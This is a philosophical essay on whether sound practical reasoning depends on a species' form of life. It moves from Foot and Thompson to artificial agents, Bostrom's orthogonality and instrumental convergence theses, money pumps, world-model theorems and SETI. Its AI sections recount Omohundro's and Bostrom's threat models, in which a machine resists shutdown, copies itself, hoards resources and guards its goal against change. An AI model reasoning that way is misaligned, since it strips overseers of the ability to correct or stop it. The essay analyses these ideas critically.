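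It matters that the borrower belongs to another species and not just to another society. Thompson distinguishes the power of speech, which belongs to human beings as a kind, from Finnish and Old Irish, which are products of history. He thinks practical reason, like the power of speech, belongs to human beings as a kind. If a human village brought up its children to keep every borrowed boat they could get away with keeping, the villagers would be human beings who reasoned badly. They couldn't excuse themselves by saying that people in their village lived this way.

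### Three layers of Foot's theory

Thompson thinks that Foot's critics often confuse three claims, which he calls logical, local and substantive Footianism. The logical claim is that practical reason can be a natural power of a species, and that the considerations its members can soundly act on depend on the species. The local claim is that human beings are a species that reasons, and that some of our reasons are not instrumental. The substantive claim adds that these reasons include justice, benevolence and prudence, so that someone who reasons well will act on them even when they conflict with her other aims.

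The logical claim conflicts with the views of both Humeans and Kantians. Humeans hold that no creature of any kind could act on a non-instrumental reason. According to Thompson, this is an extraordinarily strong claim about every possible species. It means that no creature anywhere, human or not, could return a boat simply because it had promised to. Kantians hold that any creature that reasons about what to do must be capable of more than instrumental reasoning. This rules out the borrower's species, which reasons only instrumentally, and Thompson can't see why such a species should be impossible.

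Thompson still thinks all practical reasoners have something in common. A woman who wants supper decides to cook, and lights the stove because that is part of cooking. Thompson argues that a creature that never did one thing because it would help with another wouldn't be reasoning practically at all. He compares practical reasoning to language. Every language seems to need subjects and predicates, but perhaps not a word for "I". Similarly, every practical reasoner must be able to think about means and ends, but needn't be able to act on a promise. So he accepts what thin universalists say all agents share, and disagrees with them only in thinking that some agents have more.

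I don't think the logical claim refutes either side. If Korsgaard's argument about choosing among desires is right, the borrower's species could exist only if its members never reflected on their appetites. A Humean can say that people who seem to act on a promise really act on a desire to be trustworthy. But each side needs an argument that covers every possible reasoner, and examples from human psychology won't provide one.

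One can also accept the logical claim and think that human beings happen to be like the borrower. Thompson replies that we don't appear to be. We tell a man not to abandon his friend, and we don't first ask what he wants out of life. Once we admit that such advice could be sound for some species, it is hard to see why it couldn't be sound for ours. This raises some difficulty for the Humean, though he might say that we give the advice because it is useful to have friends who follow it.

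Foot disagrees about the substantive claim with Callicles, a character in Plato who regards justice as a mere convention. Callicles can accept the logical and local claims. He thinks a healthy human being has non-instrumental reasons, but that justice isn't among them, and that people who take it seriously have had their natures stunted, like bonsai trees. Foot insists that unjust people are the stunted ones. Their disagreement is about human beings, so even if Foot is right about them, Callicles might be right about Martians. Thompson thinks Foot and her allies should admit this. He says we know no more about what would count as a reason for a Martian than about what would count as good Martian eyesight.

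This concedes a lot. If the borrower lands on Earth and takes a human fisherman's boat, we can chain up the other boats and demand this one back, but we can't tell her that she has overlooked a reason to return it. Yet the fisherman may owe it to her to keep his own promises, though she owes him no such thing, because he is human and a just human being might well keep promises to someone like her.

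### The wolf who asks why

John McDowell, who shares Foot's interest in Aristotle but distrusts appeals to facts about species, imagines a pack of wolves that suddenly acquire reason. As Whyman explains, a wolf could then step back from its urge to hunt with the others and ask why it should. Replying that wolves hunt in packs would not help, because that only describes what wolves do. Pointing out that wolves get more food by hunting together would be more helpful, but a clever wolf might notice that it could rest while the others hunted and still eat its share. It might also consider becoming a vegetarian, regardless of what its stomach was suited to digest.

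The same question arises for us. If someone asks why she should return a boat, "human beings keep their promises" is not much of an answer. Thompson agrees. He describes a man who gets up to dance because he reasons that dancing is natural to human beings, and he calls such conservatism idiotic. But the natural history of a species can describe how its members reason without being something they reason about. Someone who returns a boat because she promised is thinking about the promise and perhaps about the owner. She needn't think about her species, just as someone who sees a red tomato needn't think about the human eye.

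McDowell and Thompson disagree about what the wolf discovers when it reflects. McDowell thinks the requirements of reason exist whether or not anyone notices them, and that a good upbringing enables us to recognize them. Thompson objects that rational wolves, Martians and human beings would then all be subject to the same requirements, a view very close to Kant's. Thompson thinks reflection is a human activity, and that when we reflect we can draw only on human needs and concerns.

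Thompson's view helps least with a wolf that has just begun to reason. A pack in which every wolf could reason would presumably be a new kind of animal, so we couldn't use the natural history of ordinary wolves to judge how its members ought to reason. But the new kind wouldn't have much history of its own yet. If one of these wolves hunted for the others and another slept in the shade, it isn't clear what would make either of them defective.

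### Hursthouse on other rational animals

Rosalind Hursthouse, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), judges a social animal more specifically, by whether its traits help it to survive, continue its species, enjoy itself and avoid pain in its characteristic way, and contribute to its group. A wolf that won't hunt with the pack does badly by this standard. Human beings are harder to judge, because we have no single way of getting food or bringing up children. Hursthouse says our characteristic way of living is a rational way, meaning any way we can rightly see as good.

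A rational Martian would presumably also live in whatever way it could rightly see as good. If "rightly" means the same for Martians as for us, species makes little difference. Woodcock warns Foot's defenders against this route because it would turn their view into Kant's with unnecessary biology added. He notes that Foot and Hursthouse themselves make their norms relative to species, and suggests that they would do better to reply that each rational species has its own norms, but species that live in similar ways will probably have similar ones. If Martians raised their young slowly and relied on one another for food, we could reasonably expect them to value something like honesty.

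I find this plausible as a prediction about how Martians would behave, but less so about their reasons. The borrower's species might also raise its young slowly and rely on one another for food. Its members would then keep most of their promises, because a reputation for breaking them would hurt them. They would act differently from us only in the rare cases where nobody would find out about a broken promise or nobody could do anything about it. A similar way of life can explain why two species both return most of the boats they borrow, without showing that either regards a promise as a reason in itself.

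### If we had evolved like bees

Charles Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if human beings grew up in the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Ruse uses a similar example and concludes that ethics is relative. Darwin's passage also fits Street's argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what we value.

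Street asks us to imagine creatures who think the survival of their children is a reason to harm them, or that a kind act deserves punishment. Such creatures would leave few descendants. People in almost all human societies think the opposite, and chimpanzees seem somewhat inclined to help those who have helped them. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and that culture and reflection have also shaped our values. But if she is broadly right, we would have had very different values if our ancestors had lived very differently.

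Street argues against realists, who believe that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes. If natural selection had nothing to do with these truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had led us to them. The other option is that it favoured ancestors who could detect them, which Street thinks is poor science. We can explain why our ancestors cared for their children by saying that children who received care tended to survive, without adding that the parents had detected a truth about value.

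The form-relative view can avoid this dilemma. Thompson holds that treating justice as a reason is part of what makes us the kind of animal we are, and so part of what makes justice a reason for us. An individual can still be wrong about justice, but it is no coincidence that human beings in general have some grasp of it. But the view also implies that if the bee-like women were a real species that characteristically reasoned this way, their sisterly duty to kill might be as genuine as our duty not to.

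Defenders may reply that natural standards still apply even though they are all accidents of evolution. Cats might have had six legs, but a three-legged cat is still lame. However, a cat never has to decide whether to have four legs. A woman who is about to give up a great deal to keep a promise may hear about the bees and wonder, like McDowell's wolf, why an accident of her ancestry should matter so much.

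### Knowing our form from inside

To answer her, a defender has to explain how she knows that the promise matters. If we had to learn about human beings by observation, as a biologist learns about jellyfish, we might need a survey before we could tell whether to return a boat. Thompson argues that we know some things about our own kind without observing it. He uses an example in the style of Elizabeth Anscombe, whose work on intention he follows. A man gets up from the kitchen table to take a camera upstairs. Anyone watching would have to wait to find out where he was going, but he already knows without observing himself.

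A scar may be peculiar to one person, but Thompson thinks hunger and intentional action can occur in an individual only if they have a place in the life of its kind. So when the man knows that he is hungry, or that he is taking the camera upstairs, he can work out that he belongs to a kind of animal that gets hungry and acts on purpose. A Martian with a telescope could discover the same facts by watching us. Thompson suggests that ethical knowledge may be similar. When the woman judges that her promise is a reason, she is doing some human reasoning herself rather than reporting on how human beings reason.

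Thompson claims only to have made room for this possibility, and his examples don't show much more than that. I can tell from my hunger that my kind gets hungry. But if I feel bound by a promise, it doesn't follow that a healthy human being would feel bound by it, since my feeling may come from a bad upbringing, as Callicles would say. Thompson admits that we can tell a good upbringing from a bad one only by using the practical judgments that our own upbringing gave us. He says that our confidence in justice must be "groundless" at a certain level, and he compares it to what Kant called the fact of reason, which Kant didn't think we could derive from anything more basic.

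This isn't obviously fatal, since we can't defend logic without using logic either. But Callicles can claim to know human nature from inside with as much certainty as we do, and someone from a species in which he was right could claim the same about their own nature. Thompson can say that the other species is right about itself, but anything he says to a human Callicles already assumes that justice matters.

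Woodcock develops the point using Francis Dolarhyde, the murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon* (1981), who believes that he has become something greater than a man and that his victims matter no more than slugs. Woodcock asks why, if we partly interpret our own form of life, Dolarhyde can't interpret himself out of ours. He thinks Foot's defenders can no longer give the natural reply, that Dolarhyde has human parents and human DNA, because they denied that biological data settle the standard for the sympathetic ancestor.

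Thompson's account of the word "human" supports a better reply. He says that it works rather like "I". "I" refers to whoever is speaking, and "human" refers to the form of life at work in the speaker's own thinking. A Martian could have a word that worked in the same way and referred to Martians. A man who believes he is Napoleon still refers to himself when he says "I", and Dolarhyde still has a human form of life when he says that he has left it behind. This doesn't settle what human life requires, however, and Foot's defenders still need an account of those requirements that lets them condemn Dolarhyde without also condemning the first ancestor who felt unusual sympathy.

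### Special concern for human beings

The view has also been useful to philosophers who think we should care about human beings as such, a position Kieran Setiya defends in *Humanism* (2018). Critics call such concern speciesism because they think being human matters no more in itself than being of a certain race. They ask what human beings have that other animals lack. If the answer is reason, a baby or an adult with a severe cognitive disability may have less of it than a pig.

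On the form-relative view, if a human being who reasons well cares specially about other human beings, then that is how we ought to reason. This concern needn't rest on a quality that would impress every rational being in the universe. Martians who reason well might care more about other Martians. The view wouldn't permit us to be cruel to Martians or pigs, since a just and kind human being wouldn't be cruel to them.

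The view also treats a human being who never develops reason differently from a pig. Thompson points out that a species can have a power that some of its members never develop, as some cats are born blind. Blindness is a defect in a cat but not in a turnip, because sight belongs to the life of a cat. In the same way, a person who never learns to reason has missed something that belongs to the life of a reasoning kind, while a pig that can't reason has missed nothing. The word "defect" is unpleasant when applied to a person, but it implies no blame and doesn't make the person's life less important, and if anything the defect gives other people a reason to help.

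I think this explains why losing reason is a misfortune for a human being better than it explains why members of a kind should deserve special concern. We can agree that a blind cat is unlucky without caring more about cats than about moles. To get from misfortune to special concern, we have to assume that a human being who reasons well gives weight to the bare fact that someone is human. A racist could make a parallel claim about his own race. We can reply that a race isn't a form of life, and that he is wrong about how good human beings reason, but to show that he is wrong we would have to rely on practical judgments that he rejects.

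### What standard could a machine have?

Suppose a company builds a machine that runs its boat-hire business and promises boats to customers. The machine calculates that it could make more money by giving a promised boat to someone else. If sound reasoning depends on a form of life, we need to know whether the machine has one, and what standard applies to its reasoning if it doesn't.

The most obvious standard for judging an artificial mind is the purpose of the people who built it. Koons, in *Design and Teleology*, says that a dishwasher has the telos, or end, of washing dishes only because of what its designers and users intend, so its end is external to it. The end of an intentional human action is immanent, or internal, because acting with that intention is part of what the action is. Feser (2023) makes a similar contrast between a liana vine, which has ends of its own, and a hammock,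 which has an end that people imposed on it.

By this standard, if the company built the machine only to make money, it reasons well when it breaks its promise. If the company had built it to swindle people, it would be defective when it was honest. It sounds odd to judge a reasoner this way, though we ordinarily judge tools like this. On the form-relative view, the customer still has a complaint against the owners, who are human and ought to care about promises. Popa reaches a similar conclusion about responsibility in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. She accepts that AI systems can identify and pursue goals, but argues that we can't hold them morally responsible because they depend on the human goals and values in their design.

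The fact that people designed the machine doesn't show that it has no ends of its own. Thompson remarks that a dog could win a prize at a St Bernard show and still be badly deformed as a dog. The breeders' standard doesn't replace the one set by the dog's form of life. With the dog, though, we can say what is wrong from its own point of view, such as that it can hardly breathe. A lost booking is bad for the company or the customer, but it seems to harm the machine no more than a lost game harms a chess program.

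Parisa Moosavi, in *Will Intelligent Machines Become Moral Patients?* (2023), thinks that more intelligence won't give a machine a good of its own. She allows that a machine could have one in principle, but argues that machine learning gives us no reason to expect it. If the boat-hire machine learns from a million bookings, it will get better at hiring out boats, but hiring out boats won't be any better for the machine. Cooper (2025), in *Examining Aristotle's Substance*, is more willing to reconsider the old line between artefacts and natural things, because AI systems are becoming more autonomous. But a machine might choose its own methods, or even its own goals, and still have no telos.

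A stronger candidate would be a population of machines that repaired themselves and built their successors long after their makers had died. A biologist who landed among them might write something very like a natural history, recording that they move to high ground before the rains and replace their worn joints there. She could then recognise a broken one without knowing what anyone had built them for. I see no reason to deny that these machines had a form of their own simply because somebody designed the first of them. Whether we should also call them alive is a further question. Thompson, who regards thought as an activity of living things, would probably say that they could think only if they were alive.

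The boat-hire machine isn't like this, and we may decide that its designers' purpose doesn't set a standard for its reasoning, since their purpose needn't be a reason for the machine. If so, its reasoning is neither sound nor defective when it breaks a promise, just as a toy cat with three legs isn't lame. We could train it to keep its promises even when this was expensive, and we would have good reason to, but its earlier reasoning wouldn't have been bad. It could still make one kind of mistake, failing to take the means to its own end, as it would if its goal were to make money and it forgot to charge for the boats.

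## A machine with one arbitrary goal: means–end reasoning as the common core

Thin universalists think that the boat-hire machine's mistake, failing to take the means to its own end, is the only kind that every agent can make. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom describes their best-known example, an artificial intelligence whose only final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake, is to maximise the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can affect. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he supposes that such a machine improves itself until it far surpasses us, and then converts everything into paperclips.

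Bostrom wanted the goal to look absurd, because people tend to assume that other minds care about what we care about. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. Old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, which makes sense only if a giant insect would find a human woman attractive. Bostrom thinks a machine could be even less like us than the insect. An extraterrestrial would presumably have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury or its young, and if its species were social it might resent cheats. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. This gives some support to Kant's habit of imagining extraterrestrials with human traits, but it doesn't support imagining machines that way.

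### Any goal with any intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means roughly instrumental reason, including skill at prediction and planning. He allows for a few exceptions. A very stupid system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which agents are possible, not which ones people will build, though Bostrom suspects it would be easier to build a machine that counts grains of sand than one with human values.

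If Hume is right that beliefs alone never move us to act, then learning more would never be enough to give a machine a new goal, which would support the thesis. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume, because even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them.

Bostrom also avoids saying that the paperclip maximiser would be rational. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side and claims only that the man could be very good at getting what he wants, for example by booking all his dental appointments for Tuesdays.

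A Kantian could therefore accept the orthogonality thesis. She could say that the maximiser is clever but not a rational being, because it can't act on its idea of a law, or that it is a rational being and acts wrongly. Thompson could also accept the thesis, since he thought a species of merely instrumental reasoners possible. The thesis implies that a paperclip maximiser could exist. Thin universalists add that if the machine chooses its means well, we can't criticise it by any further standard valid for every agent. That claim needs a separate argument, which Bostrom doesn't offer because he wants to know what powerful machines would do, and a machine that wasn't fully rational could still do enormous damage.

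### Why different goals lead to similar plans

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that we can predict a good deal about how a machine will behave, even if it could have almost any goal. Its example is a robot that plays chess. Unless its designers are very careful, Omohundro thinks, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It doesn't need a fear of death or a love of property to do these things, because it can't play chess when it is off, and more computers would help it play better. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reports that Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew easily followed the argument about being turned off.

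The robot would also protect its goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) considers what would happen if someone tried to make it want to play draughts as well. It would resist, because it would play less chess if it also played draughts.

Bostrom generalises this in his instrumental convergence thesis. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain sub-goals, because these would improve their chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. For example, a machine that counts grains of sand and a machine that calculates the decimals of pi have different final goals, but both will get less done if someone turns them off. Both will probably also do better if they have more computing power and better technology, and if their goals don't change. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and an agent can pursue a sub-goal without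 feeling one. Most people, for example, file their tax returns to avoid trouble.

These sub-goals are common but not universal. Greater intelligence is useful to many agents, but Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that faces strong rivals may lose more than it gains by seizing more territory. An agent that cares only about the next five minutes has little reason to make sure it survives until next year.

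Even the sub-goal of preserving one's final goal has exceptions. An agent might miss good bargains because nobody trusts it. Bostrom says that if it could rewrite its own motives and let others inspect the result, it might make keeping its commitments a final goal. If the borrower who kept the boat could change herself in this way, she might do so to borrow more boats. She would then return them even when nobody could punish her. So an agent can have an instrumental reason to stop treating its promises merely as means.

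Even an agent with a modest goal may pursue it without limit. Suppose a machine has made exactly thirty-two paperclips, and that was its goal. Bostrom points out that it could keep counting them, then build equipment to check its counting, and so on indefinitely. Each check would make it very slightly more certain of success, and if checking didn't interfere with anything else it was designed to value, it would have no reason to stop. A person would stop after the second count because she would think she had probably got it right. The machine continues because it always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values it assigns to the possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. So the prediction depends on the machine being a maximiser as well as having a goal.

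### Paying to end up where you started

The usual argument that any competent agent must be a maximiser begins with consistency. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can offer it C, then B, then A. It prefers each offer to what it has, so it pays 1 unit each time. It ends up with A again but 3 units poorer, and the trader can start over. Philosophers call this a money pump.

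An agent that wants money, or anything money can buy, has a reason to avoid preferences that a trader can exploit. This argument seems to apply to any goal, since it works as well for paperclips as for money, but it may not apply in every situation. Bostrom discusses a similar argument about belief, in which a bookmaker sells a series of bets to someone whose degrees of confidence break the rules of probability. Each bet looks good to her, but together they guarantee her a loss. Bostrom replies that an agent who doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or who refuses to bet, has little to lose and may save effort by leaving its beliefs inconsistent. One could say the same about preferences and traders.

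This reply is weaker for circular preferences, because an agent that has them can wear itself out without a trader to exploit it. An octopus that preferred den B to den A, C to B, and A to C would exhaust itself moving between them. So most creatures that survive for long probably have few circular preferences among those they often act on.

But an agent needs more than non-circular preferences to count as a maximiser in the economist's sense. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility when its preferences satisfy several conditions. One of these is completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Many people seem to have incomplete preferences. For example, a woman offered a painting or a boat may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when a dollar is added to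 the painting. If she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the painting.

A trader could exploit her too if she accepted every trade she had no preference against. Suppose she has the painting and 1 unit of money, and he offers her the boat for both. She has no preference, so she may agree. He then offers her the painting alone for the boat, and again she may agree. She now has the painting without the money, which she likes less than what she started with. She can avoid this by never accepting anything she likes less than something she has already given up. Having given up the painting and the money, she would then refuse the painting alone and keep the boat. Nobody can pump her for money if she follows this rule, even though she still doesn't rank paintings against boats.

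Refusing the second swap doesn't mean she is acting as if she preferred the boat, because if she had owned the boat from the beginning, she could have swapped it for the painting without breaking her rule. We could still describe her as maximising something by giving a value to her whole history, including everything she has given up, but nearly any behaviour can be described that way. The money pump gives her a good reason to avoid circles and a rule to follow when she has no preference, but no reason to put everything she cares about on a single scale.

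### What a competent agent must know

Another approach starts from what an agent can do, without assuming that its preferences are consistent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *General agents contain world models*, partly because current AI agents don't satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that is sufficiently capable across a wide range of tasks must have learned a model of how its surroundings work. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an explicit representation of the world, because the world can serve as its own model.

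*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes the use of the term "world model" for several different things, including systems that generate video. Richens and colleagues use it fairly narrowly, to mean a model that gives the approximate probability that an action taken in one state of the environment will lead to another state.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent has at least two actions. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out a world in which it could break its only tool beyond repair. It can see the whole state of the environment, and it always does the same thing given the same history and goal. Goals can have many steps, such as going to the kitchen, cleaning it and then returning to the charging point, and they can offer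 alternatives, such as mending a machine or fetching an engineer. For every goal up to a certain number of steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least some fixed fraction of the best possible agent's.

The proof works by giving the agent choices and watching what it does first. Suppose it operates a machine that bends wire into paperclips, and the wire sometimes snaps. We want to know how often. We tell the agent either to press a blue button and then bend a hundred wires of which at most 10 come out whole, or to press a red button and then bend a hundred of which more than 10 come out whole. It can't control the snapping, so it does best by pressing the button for the likelier result. If it presses red, we repeat the choice with 11 in place of 10, then 12, and so on. If it switches to blue at about 70, wires must come out whole about 70 per cent of the time. We can learn this from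 the agent's choices alone, even if it can't tell us and has never considered the question.

The agent may not be perfect, so Richens and colleagues work out how far off such an estimate could be. If P is the true probability, n the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ its shortfall from the best possible success rate, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

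Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds half as often as it could, so δ is also 0.5. If it can do this for goals with 101 steps, the error is at most 0.1, and with 10,001 steps it is at most 0.01. So even an agent that often fails must have learned a lot about its environment if it can pursue long plans at all. For rare events, the bound is much looser relative to their probability, and an agent may do well without having learned about them.

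Richens and colleagues prove, however, that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action could choose perfectly and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. It only needs to know which action is best, not how good each one is.

They also trained agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment from the agents' choices, and the average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, ext ­ends the theorem to environments that the agent can only partly see and to agents that act partly at random. He also shows that the agent needs to be able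 to achieve far fewer different goals than the original theorem required.

This is one of the better candidates for something all capable agents share, because it doesn't depend on what they are made of or how they learned. But Richens and colleagues claim to have proved only that the information is present in how the agent responds to goals, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows these facts in any richer sense.

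The theorem also leaves the agent's ends open, because the experimenter supplies the goals. An agent that could make paperclips or destroy them on request would need the same model for both. This fits the orthogonality thesis, since the same knowledge serves opposite goals, but it doesn't show whether an agent that chose its own goals could choose any goal. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the paperclip maximiser, which has one goal and ignores our requests. But the maximiser would have many sub-goals, such as finding iron and repairing its machines, so it would very likely need a good model of whatever affects paperclips, though it could remain ignorant of everything else.

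### Could the machine change its goal?

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser keeps the same goal however much it learns. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls the reasoning behind this the finality argument. A rational agent judges every action by its final goal. Giving up that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so a rational agent will never give it up. Totschnig thinks this argument is mistaken and that a machine could be autonomous in Kant's sense, choosing its own principle of action.

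People sometimes change what they live for. A woman who has given years to a political cause may leave it and devote herself to her family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that she never had a final goal, only a jumble of competing instincts and social influences, and that a properly designed machine wouldn't be so disordered. Totschnig admits that this may be true of some people, but he thinks others change because they have come to see the world differently, and that a machine with a general understanding of the world could change its goal for the same reason.

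The first of his two reasons is that an agent understands its goal in terms of its beliefs about the world. He takes an example from Steve Petersen, who asks whether an object still counts as a paperclip once the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it. If the machine decided that such an object wasn't a paperclip, it would have to leave some paper and some people. We could try to avoid the problem by specifying the alloy and the dimensions, but technical terms also rest on theories that may turn out to be false. Suppose someone in the eighteenth century had ordered us to collect as much as possible of phlogiston, the substance that chemists then thought burning things gave off. We would have to give up, or work out what they would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry.

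Totschnig's other, more ambitious reason is that a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, including that a goal is pointless unless some value supports it. So it would ask what supports making paperclips, find nothing, and adopt a goal that it did consider valid.

But an agent can understand a standard without caring about it. An anthropologist may know exactly which foods a religion forbids, and why its followers think the rules matter, and still eat what she likes. The maximiser might likewise understand the sources of value very well, conclude that nothing supports making paperclips, and keep making them. The conclusion would change its behaviour only if it already wanted its goals to be valid. Human beings often do want this, but Totschnig would have to show that every general intelligence does. He admits that we can't easily tell a mark of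 intelligence from a human peculiarity when ours is the only intelligence we know well.

Totschnig's argument about meaning is stronger. It shows that keeping a goal takes more than leaving it alone, though not that the machine would drop its goal. Bostrom accepts that a machine might discover that its way of thinking about its values was confused. But Totschnig is too optimistic when he concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip machine. If we can't predict how it will come to understand paperclips, we can't be sure that its understanding will spare us. It might equally decide, for example, that an object counts as a paperclip as long as paper once existed.

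### Practices instead of final goals

Totschnig's machine changes its final goal, but it still has one. Peli Grietzer doubts that rational people have final goals. In *After Orthogonality*, a February 2026 essay in The Gradient, he argues that we act rationally by taking part in practices, such as mathematics, friendship or athletics. He defines a practice as an activity in which doing something well tends to make it possible to do more things well later, by the same standards or better ones.

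Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics. An elegant proof may suggest a new definition, which may lead to a stronger theorem. Someone who thought only in terms of final goals would ask whether mathematicians value the proof for itself or for what comes of it. Grietzer thinks this question has no good answer and that mathematicians don't need one. They try to advance mathematics by doing it well. Similarly, friends deepen a friendship by behaving as friends.

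This differs from maximising because it limits the means. A scientist who wanted to maximise the amount of truth that people believe might use bribery and propaganda whenever these worked better than publishing her results, whereas one devoted to science tries to influence its future by doing good science. Grietzer says much the same of kindness. A kind person cares whether there will be kindness in the future, but she won't be cruel today to bring it about. She may accept a slightly less kind action now if it makes a large difference later, but only up to a point.

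So far this is a description of people, much like Foot and Thompson's. But Grietzer also thinks that this form of agency may be natural in a sense that doesn't depend on species. He means, among other things, that it is stable and easy to learn, and that different rational animals, or humans and artificial neural networks, might arrive at it independently. Succeeding by acting kindly reinforces an agent's habit of kindness. An agent that maximises some future result, however, has to guard against its own methods. Grietzer imagines a government that sets up a secret police force to protect democracy and rewards it for every enemy it reports. The force may grow until it controls the government.

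The hardest problem for Grietzer is that many bad things also grow by being done well. A skilful extortionist gains money and a reputation, which help him extort more. Paperclip-making could presumably grow this way too, with each well-made batch leading to better machines and stricter standards, until there was no iron left. So even if agents of every kind tend towards practices, we still can't tell which ones. Grietzer partly concedes this when he says that some forms of "anti-excellence" can also promote themselves. He relies on kindness, honesty and similar virtues to keep the other practices in order, and these have to be practices too. He may be right that kindness spreads kindness among human beings, who need each other's help and remember how others have treated them. But it might not do so among creatures who never met or could gain nothing from one another.

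It is also unclear where a practice ends. An AI mathematician is doing mathematics when it works on a proof, and perhaps when it searches for other people's papers. Grietzer asks whether it is still doing mathematics when it takes over the Earth to get more computing power. He thinks mathematics probably has natural boundaries that exclude this, but he calls the question complex. No practice can avoid dealing with things outside itself, since even a mathematician needs an office that somebody has to build. Nobody has yet shown that neural networks tend to develop practices of their own. Grietzer describes conditions under which training might produce them, but only as a proposal for research.

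### The economist's agent

Grietzer admits that maximisers may be a natural kind of agent too. He also allows that we could describe a person devoted to a practice as maximising a utility function, though a very strange-looking one. These concessions might suggest that the maximiser is neutral, the agent that remains when we remove everything peculiar to human beings.

But taking things away from a human being doesn't leave a maximiser, because a maximiser has features that means–end reasoning doesn't require. A woman who lights the stove to cook her supper is reasoning about means and ends, but she may have several ends she has never ranked, she may drop one of them next year, and she will stop cooking when there is enough to eat. The paperclip maximiser has a single end that it never drops, can compare any two outcomes, and doesn't care how it brings them about. These features describe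 the ideal agent of economics, who ranks every outcome open to him and always picks the best. Omohundro was fairly open about this, listing "Rational Economic Behavior" among the keywords of his 2008 paper.

The economist's agent is still a useful model. Economists know that shoppers don't rank every possible basket of groceries, but they make good predictions by treating shoppers as if they did. Engineers can also build machines that resemble maximisers, for instance by scoring them on how much reward they collect. If someone did build a powerful maximiser, Bostrom's warnings would apply to it whether or not other agents were like it. But the possibility of such a machine doesn't show that every intelligent agent must be like it.

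Someone who made that inference would probably look for the wrong things on other planets. Bostrom argues that an extremely wide range of final goals would give a superintelligence without rivals a reason to send out self-copying probes and gather resources from as much of the universe as it could reach. If we assumed that all intelligent life behaved this way, we would expect any advanced civilisation to be very conspicuous. We might then overlook one that had spent a million years on mathematics and friendship and had never wanted a second planet.

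The same model can also lead us to attribute a mind to something that has none. Richens and colleagues point out that the mathematics economists use to infer beliefs and desires from choices may let us assign both to a device that chooses at random. Such a device would have learned nothing about the world and would not be trying to do anything, but it could look like a rational agent with unusual preferences.

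## A signal from another civilisation: recognising minds by interpretation

A civilisation that cared only for mathematics and friendship might never send a probe to another planet, but we could still find it if one of its radio transmitters was powerful enough. Astronomers who search for intelligent life elsewhere mostly look for signs of technology. They don't have to know what its makers want or are made of, as long as they can tell its effects from those of natural processes. Jill Tarter, a pioneer of the search, called such signs technosignatures in 2007. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018) quotes her as writing that if we found some, we could infer that intelligent technologists existed at some time.

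### Minds without transmitters

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) uses a practical definition of intelligence. For Tarter and Miller, in *Detecting Intelligence*, it is the ability to build a transmitter. *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (2018) defines it slightly more broadly, as the ability to deliberately engineer technology that astronomers might detect. Nobody seems to think this is the word's ordinary meaning. The committee advised against treating "intelligent" and "technological" as synonyms in general, and *Taxonomy and Jargon in SETI as an Interdisciplinary Field of Study* (2018) keeps "intelligence" mainly because the word is too well established to replace. Tarter wanted to drop the name SETI. According to *'Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence' Needs a New Name, SETI Pioneer Says*, she told a committee meeting that researchers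 can't define intelligence and "sure as hell don't know how to detect it remotely", so they use technology as a proxy.

Taken literally, the definition implies that nobody on Earth was intelligent when Kant wrote about Saturn. DeMarines (2026), in *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence*, points out that powerful radio signals have been leaving Earth for only about a hundred years, whereas life began to alter the atmosphere detectably about three and a half billion years ago. A distant observer would have seen signs of life and then, suddenly, signs of technology, and would have missed the first nervous systems, tools, languages and writing. The woman at the kitchen window counts as intelligent only because other humans can build transmitters. The octopus doesn't count, and the creature that stops leaks with a magnetic field counts only if its effects reach us.

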